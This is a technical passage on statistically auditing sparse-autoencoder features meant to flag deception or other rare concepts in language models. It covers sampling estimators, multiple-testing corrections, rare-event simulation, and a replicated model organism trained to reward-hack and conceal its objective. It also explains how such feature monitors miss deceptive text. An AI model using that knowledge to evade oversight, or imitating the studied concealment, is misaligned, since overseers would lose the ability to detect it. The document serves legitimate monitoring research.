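A low elusion rate doesn't mean high sensitivity. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that calculating recall (sensitivity) requires knowing how many relevant documents the whole collection contains. The worked feature has an elusion rate of 2 in a million and a sensitivity of 80%. A feature that caught only 50 cases and missed the same 200 would have the same elusion rate but a sensitivity of 20%.

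Elusion samples work much better for common concepts. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. Reviewers read 300 of the 70,000 it leaves out and find nothing relevant, then read 500 of the selected ones and find 100 relevant. Together, these samples give 95% confidence that the filter's sensitivity is at least 85%. But relevant sentences make up about 6% of that collection, thousands of times the prevalence in the worked example.

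### Two-phase sampling

Survey statisticians study rare cases with two-phase sampling. They take a quick measurement of everyone, then a slower one of a sample drawn mostly from the people the first measurement picks out. In a feature audit, the quick measurement is the second detector's score for each silent snippet. The auditor uses these scores to group the snippets into strata and draws a random sample from each stratum at a chosen rate. A judge labels the sampled snippets, and the auditor weights each label by the inverse of the snippet's chance of selection. For example, if the auditor samples one in ten snippets from a stratum, each miss found there counts as ten.

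Horvitz and Thompson published the general estimator in 1952:

estimated misses = y₁/π₁ + y₂/π₂ + y₃/π₃ + …

where yᵢ is 1 if labelled snippet i contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. When the rate is the same throughout each stratum, this becomes

estimated misses = N₁k₁/n₁ + N₂k₂/n₂ + …

where stratum h has Nₕ snippets, of which the judge labels nₕ and finds kₕ misses. Its variance is approximately the sum over strata of

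Nₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) ÷ nₕ

where pₕ is the share of the stratum that are misses. The estimate is unbiased even if the second detector is bad, provided that every silent snippet has some chance of selection. A bad detector just makes it noisier.

Suppose the second detector's 100,000 highest-scoring silent snippets contain 150 of the 200 misses, and the auditor labels 10,000 snippets from each stratum.

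| Stratum | Snippets | Misses | Labels | Misses found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top | 100,000 | 150 | 10,000 | 15 | 10 |
| Rest | 99.9 million | 50 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 9,990 |

The auditor will typically find about 15 misses in the top stratum and none in the rest, and so estimate 150 misses. The standard error is about 39, or about 37 after correcting for the sample covering a tenth of the top stratum. The estimated sensitivity is then 800 out of 950, or 84%, with a 95% interval from roughly 76% to 90%. The true sensitivity is 80%. Reading 20,000 silent snippets at random would take as long and have a 96% chance of finding no misses.

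But this interval assumes that the lower stratum contains no cases because none turned up in the sample from it. Finding no cases among 10,000 labels is still consistent with about 30,000 misses in that stratum, so the lower bound on sensitivity is under 3%, no better than with random reading.

The auditor also has a 0.5% chance of finding a miss in the lower stratum. The estimate would then jump by 9,990 misses, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to about 7%. These rare jumps make the estimator right on average, but they raise its true standard error to about 710. In the other 99.5% of audits, the standard error calculated from the data would be only about 39.

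The mathematics also gives an allocation of labels that minimises the variance, which Neyman described in 1934. The number of labels in each stratum should be proportional to

Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

For rare events, the rule allocates labels to each stratum roughly in proportion to the square root of the product of its snippets and its misses. If labels cost more in some strata, one also divides by the square root of the cost per label. In this example, the rule puts about 95% of the labels in the lower stratum. The standard error falls from 710 to about 530, still more than twice the true number of misses, and the auditor still has a 99% chance of finding no misses in that stratum. It seems better to spend nearly all the labels on the top stratum and look for other evidence about the rest.

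The judge's mistakes matter much more in the lower stratum. A language model with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly mark about 100 of the 10,000 snippets in each sample, which in the lower stratum would add about a million false misses to the estimate. A person should reread the marked snippets, which takes a few hours. But people also disagree with each other. Grossman and Cormack report that when two competent teams review the same documents, one team marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents that the other does.

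### What would justify a guarantee

Random reading would take about 375,000 labels to show that the feature catches at least half the cases, and so misses no more than 800. If the auditor first read the whole top stratum and found its 150 misses, the feature could pass only if the rest contained no more than 650. Confirming this would take about 460,000 more labels, with no misses among them. The feature would pass 79% of the time with this approach, compared with slightly less than half with random reading, but the auditor would need more than four years to do the reading.

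A cleverer method can't reduce the number of labels much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number required grows in proportion to N₀/m, where N₀ is the number of items the filter left out and m is the number of misses to rule out. Their result covers any procedure that is valid however the misses are distributed, including one that uses the labels so far to choose what to read next. In the worked example, a procedure with 95% confidence that also passes a perfect feature 95% of the time has to read at least about 112,000 silent snippets on average. Adding a second detector doesn't lower this minimum unless the auditor assumes something about how well that detector works.

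Written examples can partly support such an assumption. If the feature fired on 320 of 400 written positives, the auditor could run the second detector on the other 80. If 60 of those scored high enough for the top stratum, the detector would have caught 75% of the feature's misses on the written examples. Dividing the estimated 150 misses in the top stratum by 0.75 gives 200, the correct total, with a standard error of about 53. This works only if the second detector catches the same share of real misses as of written ones. A detector that finds blatant cases more easily could leave many subtle ones in the lower stratum.

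The auditor can also improve the second detector while reading. Grossman and Cormack recommend continuous active learning, in which reviewers read the highest-scoring documents, retrain the classifier on their labels and repeat until few of the highest-scoring documents left are relevant. This is a good way to find misses, but the documents they read aren't a random sample, so the reviewers still need one to check the result.

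Each test needs a new random sample. If an auditor reads the misses, adds a feature that catches them and then tests both features together on the same labels, the result will be too favourable. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the filter to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels that will certify it. They allow auditors to use old labels to design the next version, but not to certify it.

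### Feature absorption

Some misses happen because a narrower feature fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied SAE features that seemed to fire on words beginning with a particular letter. One looked like a feature for "starts with S", but it didn't fire on "short". A feature for "short" fired and supplied the information about the first letter.

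Training encourages this because it penalises the SAE for using more features than it needs. "Short" always begins with S, so the SAE can include some of the "starts with S" direction in the feature for "short" and leave the general feature off. It then gets an equally good reconstruction with one fewer feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

"A is for Absorption" reproduces feature absorption in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's version of the more general feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present.

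The researchers tested whether the feature for "short" carried the missing information by switching it off and measuring how well the model could still identify the first letter. Switching it off had a much larger effect than switching off any other feature. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in SAEs that were wider or used fewer features at a time. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs. The measured rates of absorption are probably too low, because Chanin and colleagues counted a case only when the general feature did not fire at all and one other feature had by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to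 partial absorption and to absorption by several features at once.

A general deception feature could similarly stop firing on, say, falsified test results if a narrower feature covered them. Such misses are worse than random ones. A feature with 80% sensitivity that missed snippets at random would fire at least once in a three-snippet deception 99% of the time, but one that always missed a certain kind of deception would miss it however many snippets it spanned. Systematic misses are easier to fix, though, because an auditor who finds several of the same kind can look for the feature that fires on them and monitor it too.

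### Choosing a second detector

A useful second detector gives high scores to the cases the feature misses. Its performance on the cases the feature already catches doesn't matter for this purpose. Ideally, it works differently from the feature, so that the two tend not to fail on the same text.

Keyword searches are fast and don't depend on the model's activations. They could work fairly well for an obscure pathogen, which has a limited number of names, but would miss indirect references. They are a poor choice for deception, because people and models can deceive without using any particular words. Blair and Maron's searchers did badly even though they could revise their search terms.

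A language-model judge can recognise concepts that have no characteristic words, and it reads the text instead of the activations. In Anthropic's search of 160,000 snippets, the judge found passages that the highlighted features had missed. But a judge will probably miss deception that isn't visible in the text, and reading 100 million snippets with a capable model is expensive. Scores are more useful than yes-or-no answers, because a judge that marked 90% of the misses and 1% of everything else would produce a stratum of a million snippets with only 180 misses, or about one in 5,600.

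A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations using labelled examples, finds missed cases much faster. Chanin and colleagues' probes identified first letters better than any of the SAE features they tested, and they used the probes to find words that the features had missed. But a probe needs training examples and may learn the wrong thing from them. Anthropic trained one bioweapons classifier on features and another on raw activations, and both failed when harmful prompts included academic formatting. If an auditor had used one to check the other, those prompts would have ended up in the lower stratum.

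Checking other SAE features takes the least extra work, because the scan has already recorded where they fire. This is especially promising for absorption, since the narrower feature fires exactly where the general one fails. Chanin and colleagues identified such features partly by comparing their directions with a probe's. The "short" feature matched the probe only about a fifth as strongly as the main "starts with S" feature did, so an auditor would have to look well beyond the best match. Related features can't help an auditor find missed cases of a concept that the SAE as a whole represents badly.

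An auditor can combine several of these detectors by putting a snippet in the top stratum if any of them gives it a high score. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* takes a similar approach in medicine, extending Begg and Greenes's correction to three screening tests at once.

None of the feature studies mentioned here used the full two-phase design. Anthropic's judge rated every snippet in its sample, and Tian and colleagues tested features on newly written text. Chanin and colleagues came closest. They used a probe as a second detector to find misses, then examined all the misses for each letter, or a random 200 if there were more. But they did not sample the words that both the probe and the feature had missed. They also didn't need a judge, because they studied a common property that a computer can check from the spelling.

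### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The same calculation can estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between two detectors:

estimated total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose the feature finds 800 cases and a second detector finds 750, of which 600 are the same. The estimated total is 800 × 750 ÷ 600 = 1,000. The feature's estimated sensitivity is the share of the second detector's cases that it also finds, which is 600 out of 750, or 80%. The auditor doesn't have to read the text that neither detector selected, but has to assume that the feature and the second detector find cases independently.

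Two detectors often don't miss cases independently, because some cases are easier for every detector. If the second detector found 760 of the 800 cases the feature caught but only 50 of the 200 it missed, the estimated total would be about 853 and the estimated sensitivity 94%, when the true sensitivity is 80%. The 150 cases that both missed would not appear in the data. An absorbing feature biases the estimate in the other direction, because it fires mainly where the general feature doesn't. If it found 150 of the misses and only 15 of the other cases, the estimated sensitivity would be 9%, so an absorbing feature is very useful for finding misses but unsuitable for capture-recapture.

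With more than two detectors, an auditor can use Chao's estimator. In its simplest form, the number of cases that no detector found is about

f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number found by exactly one detector and f₂ the number found by exactly two. With 60 and 90, for example, the estimate is 20 unseen cases. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the method to a committee of classifiers to decide when reviewers can stop reading. In one run, the estimate fluctuated drastically at first and settled down as more documents were found by several members.

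Chao's estimator allows for some cases being harder to find than others, but it gives only a lower bound on the total number of cases. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the feature catches, so the estimator gives an upper bound on sensitivity. The estimator can therefore help show that a feature misses too many cases, but not that it misses few.

### Many machine labels and a few human ones

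Recent statistical methods combine machine labels for everything with human labels for a small sample. The best known is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form, the estimated prevalence is

average machine label + average of (human label − machine label)

The first average covers all the text. The second covers the sample people labelled and corrects the machine's bias, so the estimate is valid even if the machine is often wrong.

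This works well on the firing snippets, where the concept is common. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, an auditor could measure precision with up to about 60% fewer human labels. It fails on the whole corpus. With 10,000 random human labels, the judge's false positives alone would give the estimate a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, a hundred times the prevalence. Using the human labels alone would give a standard error about 30 times smaller. A later version of the method gives the machine labels less weight when they are unhelpful, but even the best weight would reduce the variance here by less than 0.1% compared with using the human labels alone.

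The human labels have to come mostly from text that the machine rates as likely to contain the concept. Active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2021, chooses the most informative examples to label next and reweights the results to remove the bias. It resembles two-phase sampling with rates that change as labels come in, and it has the same weakness. A snippet that the machine rates as very unlikely to contain the concept has little chance of selection, so a miss found there would receive a very large weight.

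## Testing many features at once

The sample sizes in the earlier sections apply when the auditor has already chosen a feature. Often the auditor has to find one first, by running deceptive and honest texts through a model and searching a million features for those that separate the two. With so many candidates, some will separate the texts by chance.

### Two error rates

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature has no real connection with deception. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If an audit tested a million features and none had any connection with deception, about 50,000 would still have p-values below 0.05.

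*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations still correlated significantly with whether the review was positive.

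One way to correct for testing many features is to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of making even one false discovery. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with a threshold of 0.05 and a million features, each feature needs a p-value below 5 in 100 million. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, even when the events are related. The correction therefore holds when many features fire on the same texts.

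The other common target is the false discovery rate, the share of discoveries that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the search. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k ÷ m) × q

where m is the number of features and q is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. It then accepts the k features with the smallest p-values. Suppose the hundredth smallest of a million p-values is 1 in 100,000. Luck alone would produce about 10 p-values that small, so about 10% of the 100 features are probably false, and the procedure accepts them all at q = 0.1. This cut-off is 200 times looser than Bonferroni's. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

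A false discovery rate of 10% is acceptable for a list of features to investigate, but too high for a safety claim that rests on one of them. The rate is an average over the list, and the features that barely passed are more likely to be false positives.

### The fewest firings that can count

Rare features have a further problem, which is that they may fire too seldom to pass a corrected test whatever the result. Suppose the auditor has equal numbers of deceptive and honest texts, and a feature fires on f of them. If firing has nothing to do with deception, each firing is equally likely to fall on either kind of text. The most convincing result possible is that all f fall on deceptive texts, and the probability of that by luck is about

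½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2^(−f)

A one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the expected direction, can't be much lower than this. *Identifying statistically significant combinatorial markers for survival analysis* gives the exact minimum as C(n, f) ÷ C(N, f), where n of the N texts are deceptive and C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose f texts from n.

To pass the Bonferroni threshold for a million features, a feature needs at least 25 firings, even if all of them are on deceptive texts. The smallest possible p-value is about 6 in 100 million with 24 firings, which just misses the threshold, and 3 in 100 million with 25. A feature needs 30 firings in total if one is on an honest text, and 34 if two are. A feature that fired on ten deceptive texts and no honest ones would fail, even if it were a perfect detector of one kind of deception.

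The statistician R. E. Tarone pointed out in 1990 that when the data are counts, some tests can't reach significance whatever the outcome, so their power is zero. Gutknecht and Wibral (2023), in *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction*, give an example with two groups of ten brain networks. A pattern of connections that occurs in only two of the 20 networks can't have a two-sided p-value below about 0.47.

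Testing on texts chosen because they contain the concept solves much of this problem. The feature in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it should fire on about 25 of 32 deceptive texts, however rare deception is in ordinary text. The sliver feature has a sensitivity of 0.04, so it would need 625 deceptive texts to fire 25 times on average, and about 850 for a 95% chance of at least 25 firings.

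The auditor can also add honest texts, which are easy to collect. If deceptive texts make up a tenth of the set, the minimum p-value is about 0.1^f instead of 0.5^f. The table shows the fewest firings that can pass a one-sided Bonferroni test at 5%, assuming a large set of texts and no firings on honest ones.

| Features tested | Equal numbers of texts | 9 honest texts per deceptive one | 99 honest texts per deceptive one |
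|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 million | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| 34 million | 30 | 9 | 5 |

The four firings in the right-hand column are convincing only if they are independent. Four snippets from one document could easily be a single coincidence. The auditor still has to match the honest texts to the deceptive ones, because correcting for multiple testing would not remove features that respond only to writing style.

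### Corrections that allow for rare features

Tarone also proposed a correction that leaves out tests that can't reach significance. It divides 0.05 by k instead of by the number of features, where k is the smallest number for which at most k features could reach a p-value of 0.05 ÷ k. Suppose that only 20,000 of the million features fire at least 19 times. The lowest p-value possible with 19 firings is about 1.9 in a million, and 0.05 ÷ 20,000 is 2.5 in a million, so k is 20,000. The threshold is 50 times looser than Bonferroni's, and 19 firings are enough instead of 25.

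This helps test the features that fire fairly often. The other 980,000 features can't be tested, so their relevance remains unknown. An auditor who reports that a search found no deception feature should also report how many features fired often enough to be found.

Gutknecht and Wibral also describe a method that accounts for features firing together, which SAE features often do. The auditor randomly shuffles the "deceptive" and "honest" labels, recalculates every p-value and records the smallest, then repeats this many times. The threshold is the value that the smallest p-value falls below in only 5% of the shuffles. This takes no extra scanning or labelling. If several snippets come from each document, the auditor should shuffle the labels of whole documents rather than individual snippets.

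### Naming features in advance and holding texts back

The surest way to reduce the correction is to test fewer features. If the auditor names ten features before looking at the results, each needs only 8 firings in a balanced set, and a single named feature needs 5. Choosing which features to name is difficult because the obvious guide is their labels, and most of the deception labels proved unreliable in the social deduction game.

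An auditor who doesn't know which feature to name in advance can search one set of texts for candidates and test them on another. If the search produces a shortlist of 100 features, each needs 11 firings in the confirmation set. Splitting a single set in half saves fewer firings, because a feature also has to fire often enough in the discovery half to make the shortlist. If a million features unrelated to deception each fired 12 times in that half, about 244 would fire only on deceptive texts by luck, more than enough to fill the shortlist.

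The main benefit of separate confirmation texts is that the auditor can do anything with the discovery texts, such as trying several thresholds or reading examples, without invalidating the final test.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, then used 1,755 other prompts to measure the effects of changing those features. A strong association often did little to predict what would happen when they changed a feature. In one example, the open model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, but the pattern held more widely. Where switching off a feature had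 any effect, predictions based on association got its direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes.

A feature needs only a reliable association with deception to serve as an alarm, but that association doesn't show that the feature causes the deception. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a candidate when it shows an association, validated when it passes tests on held-out data and matched controls, and causal only when changing it has the expected effect.

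### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses another method, called model-X knockoffs, to control the false discovery rate. For every feature, the method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the labels. A regression then predicts the labels from the originals and the knockoffs together. Each feature gets a score:

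W = |weight of the original| − |weight of the knockoff|

If a feature is irrelevant, its original and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. The method accepts every feature with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

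Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The study tested the 512 features with the highest average activation out of the SAE's 32,768. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of them passed.

Some of the other 75% may have been too weakly related to the labels for a sample this small to detect, so failing the test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that they carry no relevant signal. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the knockoffs imitate the features. The study drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but a rare feature's activations are almost always zero.

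The method is a poor fit for rare features in other ways. Choosing the 512 most active features excludes nearly all rare ones, and the ten highest-scoring features fired on between 5% and 74% of the sentences. The paper acknowledges that this selection may miss rare but important features. The feature in the worked example would fire, on average, about 0.04 times in 4,096 snippets. Because of the 1 in the formula, the method at q = 0.1 selects either no features or at least ten, so it could never return a deception feature on its own.

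### Comparison with random baselines

All these corrections apply to tests of whether a feature is related to the labels. That relationship can remain significant after correction and still reveal little about what the model has learned, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the words in its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on such a network and checking that the trained one gives a clearly stronger result.

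Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison by randomising parts of the SAE instead of the language model. The first baseline kept the decoder directions fixed at random values during training, the second did the same with the encoder, and the third let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The researchers trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, mainly using the open model Gemma-2-2B.

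The baselines came close to the trained SAEs on several standard tests. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on how well labels predict where features fire, 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact without disturbing others. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

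The results are less damning than those averages suggest. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the single-feature test and 20 of 30 on the fact-editing test. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for their labels. The baseline with limited movement was also far from random. Its encoder could learn freely, and its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 perpendicular). A direction can meet that condition and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction.

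An auditor can use the same check on a search for deception features. If the best feature in a partly random SAE separates the texts almost as well as the best one in the trained SAE, the result isn't good evidence that training isolated deception. The feature might still be useful for flagging deception, provided it also works on new texts.

The study provides less evidence about rare features, because its labelling test used 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE. Its experiment with artificial data is more relevant. It used 3,200 known features with firing probabilities from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, and the best recovered 43%, nearly all among the most frequent. This is much worse than the earlier result on artificial data, where the rarest features fired far more often. The researchers also looked at image features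 that fired less than 0.1% of the time. Some from trained SAEs represented clearer concepts than random ones, but many were ambiguous.

### Rare features that shared one direction

Some rare features may be artifacts of SAE training. In 2023, an early replication of Anthropic's first work on SAEs in language models found that about 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Of these, 97.5% had almost the same encoder direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average. The rare features didn't seem interpretable, and removing them lowered a measure of reconstruction quality only from 92% to 91%.

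The cause is unclear. A second SAE with a different random start learned almost the same direction, which suggests that the direction reflected something in the model. But an SAE trained on another model had few ultra-rare features. These were small early experiments, and later SAEs use different training methods, so the 60% figure may not hold for them.

On one input, 95% of the ultra-rare features fired together. If a cluster like this happened to fire mostly on deceptive texts, a search would return many apparent discoveries that were really one coincidence. Before counting several rare features as separate evidence, an auditor should compare their encoder directions and check whether they fire on the same texts.

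### Forty-three features for concealment

A search for features that track concealment illustrates these problems. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B to exploit flaws in the system that scores its responses and to hide that it was doing so. They published pairs of responses to the same prompts, with one response concealing this objective and the other confessing it. Hoffend reports in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* that a comparison of 3,573 pairs found 43 features that were more active during concealment.

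The search covered 65,536 features and used a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.76 in a million, which is the right correction for that many features. However, one of the five features published as passing had a p-value of 4.5 in a million, about six times the threshold.

The sample is large enough for common features, but the method probably excluded most rare ones. It averaged the model's activations over each response before passing them to the SAE. A feature's signal on one token of a 200-token response would shrink to 1/200 of its strength, often too little to make it fire. Hoffend acknowledges that this may have hidden some features. Only 11 features besides the 43 had p-values below 0.001, but chance would have produced dozens if all 65,536 were firing. Some features may also have been missing from the start, because Goodfire, which made the SAE, says it removed about 3.5% of the features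 for this model, including harmful and dead ones.

A feature can have a tiny p-value and still be a poor way to detect concealment. The smallest published p-value was about 5 × 10^(−30). With this many responses, that corresponds to a difference in average activation of only about 0.27 standard deviations between concealing and confessing responses. If the activations followed a bell curve, the feature would activate more strongly on a randomly chosen concealing response than on a randomly chosen confessing one about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

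The biggest weakness is the lack of a proper held-out test. Sheshadri and colleagues used the pairs to train the model to conceal its objective, and sampled some of the responses with an instruction to hide it. The features may therefore track the style of those responses. One fired on stock phrases about being an AI language model, and another on praise for the user's question. The praise feature still showed half as large a difference when the same responses were run through the original Llama model, which never had this training. The effect also disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation, which is what a model would normally process in use. The Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of features tested, but not for trying different ways to analyse them.

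Hoffend's follow-up used the same pairs with versions of the model from different stages of training. Before the model learned to hide its objective, one feature was less active during concealment, but afterwards it was more active. An alarm based on this feature could therefore fail when a developer retrains the model.

A better test would fix the list of 43 features and run them token by token on new conversations. Gutknecht and Wibral recommend McNemar's test for paired data, which here would count only the pairs where a feature fires on one response and not the other. With 43 features, each would need at least 10 such pairs, and it would have to fire on the concealing response in all of them. A new search of all 65,536 features would require at least 21 such pairs per feature.

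## Estimating how often rare inputs trigger a response

Scanning ordinary text is enough to measure the firing rate of the feature in the worked example, which fires on 1 snippet in 100,000. Scanning becomes impractical for much rarer responses. Estimating a rate of one in a billion snippets to within 10% would take 100 billion snippets, or about 13 trillion tokens. Rare-event simulation needs far fewer snippets because it samples inputs that are more likely to trigger the response, then corrects the estimate for that bias. Researchers have tested it on small language models, where they could check the true probabilities by brute force.

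### From output tokens to features

The experiments ask how often a model gives a particular response when its inputs come from a known distribution. The same input always produces the same response, so the only randomness is in which input the model receives. The probability of the response is

P = sum over all inputs x of p(x) × I(x)

where p(x) is the probability of input x, and I(x) is 1 if x triggers the response and 0 if it doesn't.

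A feature's firing rate has the same form. The model and the encoder compute the same strength whenever they process the same text, so I(x) is 1 when that strength exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. A feature's rate may even be easier to estimate than an output token's, because in the simplest SAEs a feature fires when one weighted sum of activations passes a threshold, whereas an output token has to outscore about 48,000 others in the models tested. But none of the studies below estimated a feature's firing rate, so we can only infer that their methods would work for one. The methods would also give only the rate, so the auditor would still need labels to find out what the firings mean.

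### Importance sampling

Instead of drawing inputs from p, an auditor can draw them from another distribution q, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = sum over all inputs x of q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × I(x)

The ratio in brackets is the weight of the input, w(x). With n draws from the proposal, the estimate is

estimated P = [w(x₁)I(x₁) + w(x₂)I(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)I(xₙ)] ÷ n

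This estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every input that can trigger the response. The inverse-probability weights for labels in two-phase sampling work the same way.

The ideal proposal contains only triggering inputs, in their original proportions, so that q(x) = p(x)I(x) ÷ P. Every weight then equals P, so a single draw gives P exactly. Auditors can't use this proposal directly, because calculating the weights requires knowing P, but the closer a proposal is to it, the fewer draws they need.

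Suppose a feature fires on every snippet that names a certain toxin, and one snippet in a million names it. The auditor samples from a proposal distribution in which half the snippets name the toxin and the other half are ordinary snippets that don't. Each snippet that names the toxin has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.000002. About 500 of 1,000 draws will name it, which gives an estimate of about one in a million, with a standard error of about 3% of that estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion snippets to be as accurate.

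Now suppose the feature also fires on the toxin's chemical formula, which the auditor didn't think of. The formula appears in 4 snippets in a million, never alongside the name, so the true firing rate is 5 in a million. Under the proposal, only about 2 draws in a million contain the formula, so 1,000 draws will include none 99.8% of the time. The auditor then reports a rate of one in a million, give or take 3%, which is a fifth of the true rate. In the other 0.2% of cases, the draws include a snippet with the formula, which has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 2,000 in a million, 400 times too high. The estimate is still right on average, but almost every auditor who uses this method will get a rate that is much too low, with a narrow margin of error.

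### Effective sample size

The usual check on weighted draws is the effective sample size. For a rare response, the useful version counts only the draws that trigger it:

effective sample size = (sum of w(x)I(x))² ÷ sum of (w(x)I(x))²

If all the triggering draws have the same weight, this is simply their number. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, because the estimate depends mostly on a single draw. The relative standard error is approximately

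√(1 ÷ effective sample size − 1 ÷ n)

which gives the 3% in the toxin example, where the effective sample size is 500 and n is 1,000.

But the effective sample size is calculated only from the auditor's draws, so it would be about 500 whether or not the feature also fired on the formula. A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but the proposal may still miss some kinds of trigger when the value is high.

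A more informative check is to find triggering texts another way, such as by scanning ordinary text or asking a different team to search, and calculate their weights under the proposal. A single snippet containing the formula would expose the problem, because its weight is a million times that of a snippet containing the name.

### Searching for inputs that produce a token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling against known probabilities. They estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top choice for the next token, using small transformers with one, two or four layers.

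The inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, Python tokens ending in a colon, and capital letters after "He screamed:". Each token was drawn independently, which makes an input's probability, p(x), easy to calculate but makes the inputs unlike real text. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities, then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. With that budget, ordinary sampling would have about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million token at least once, and less than a 0.01% chance for a one-in-a-billion token.

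They built two importance sampling methods. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes how likely each token is at each position:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(s ÷ T)

Here s estimates how much putting that token in that position would raise the model's score for the target. It is computed from the gradient, averaged over inputs from the new distribution. T is a temperature, and lowering it concentrates the draws on the tokens with the highest s. Because ITGIS still draws each token independently, it does badly when the target depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

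Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(target's score on x ÷ T)

MHIS samples from this distribution by taking a random walk through possible inputs, since nobody can draw from it directly. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to q(x) in the long run. The walk can find combinations that ITGIS misses, but if it starts near one kind of trigger, it may never reach another.

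### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton also tested two methods that work without finding a triggering input. One of them, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), runs the model on ordinary inputs and measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates the chance that the gap closes.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the activations just before the model turns them into token scores. It first whitens them, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then splits each activation into a part along a direction that leads towards the target token and a part containing everything else. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. Sorting the first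 parts lets a computer quickly count the pairs that produce the target, without testing every pair.

QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. If texts with an extreme first part also tend to have an extreme second part, QLD can badly misestimate how often the two combine to produce the target.

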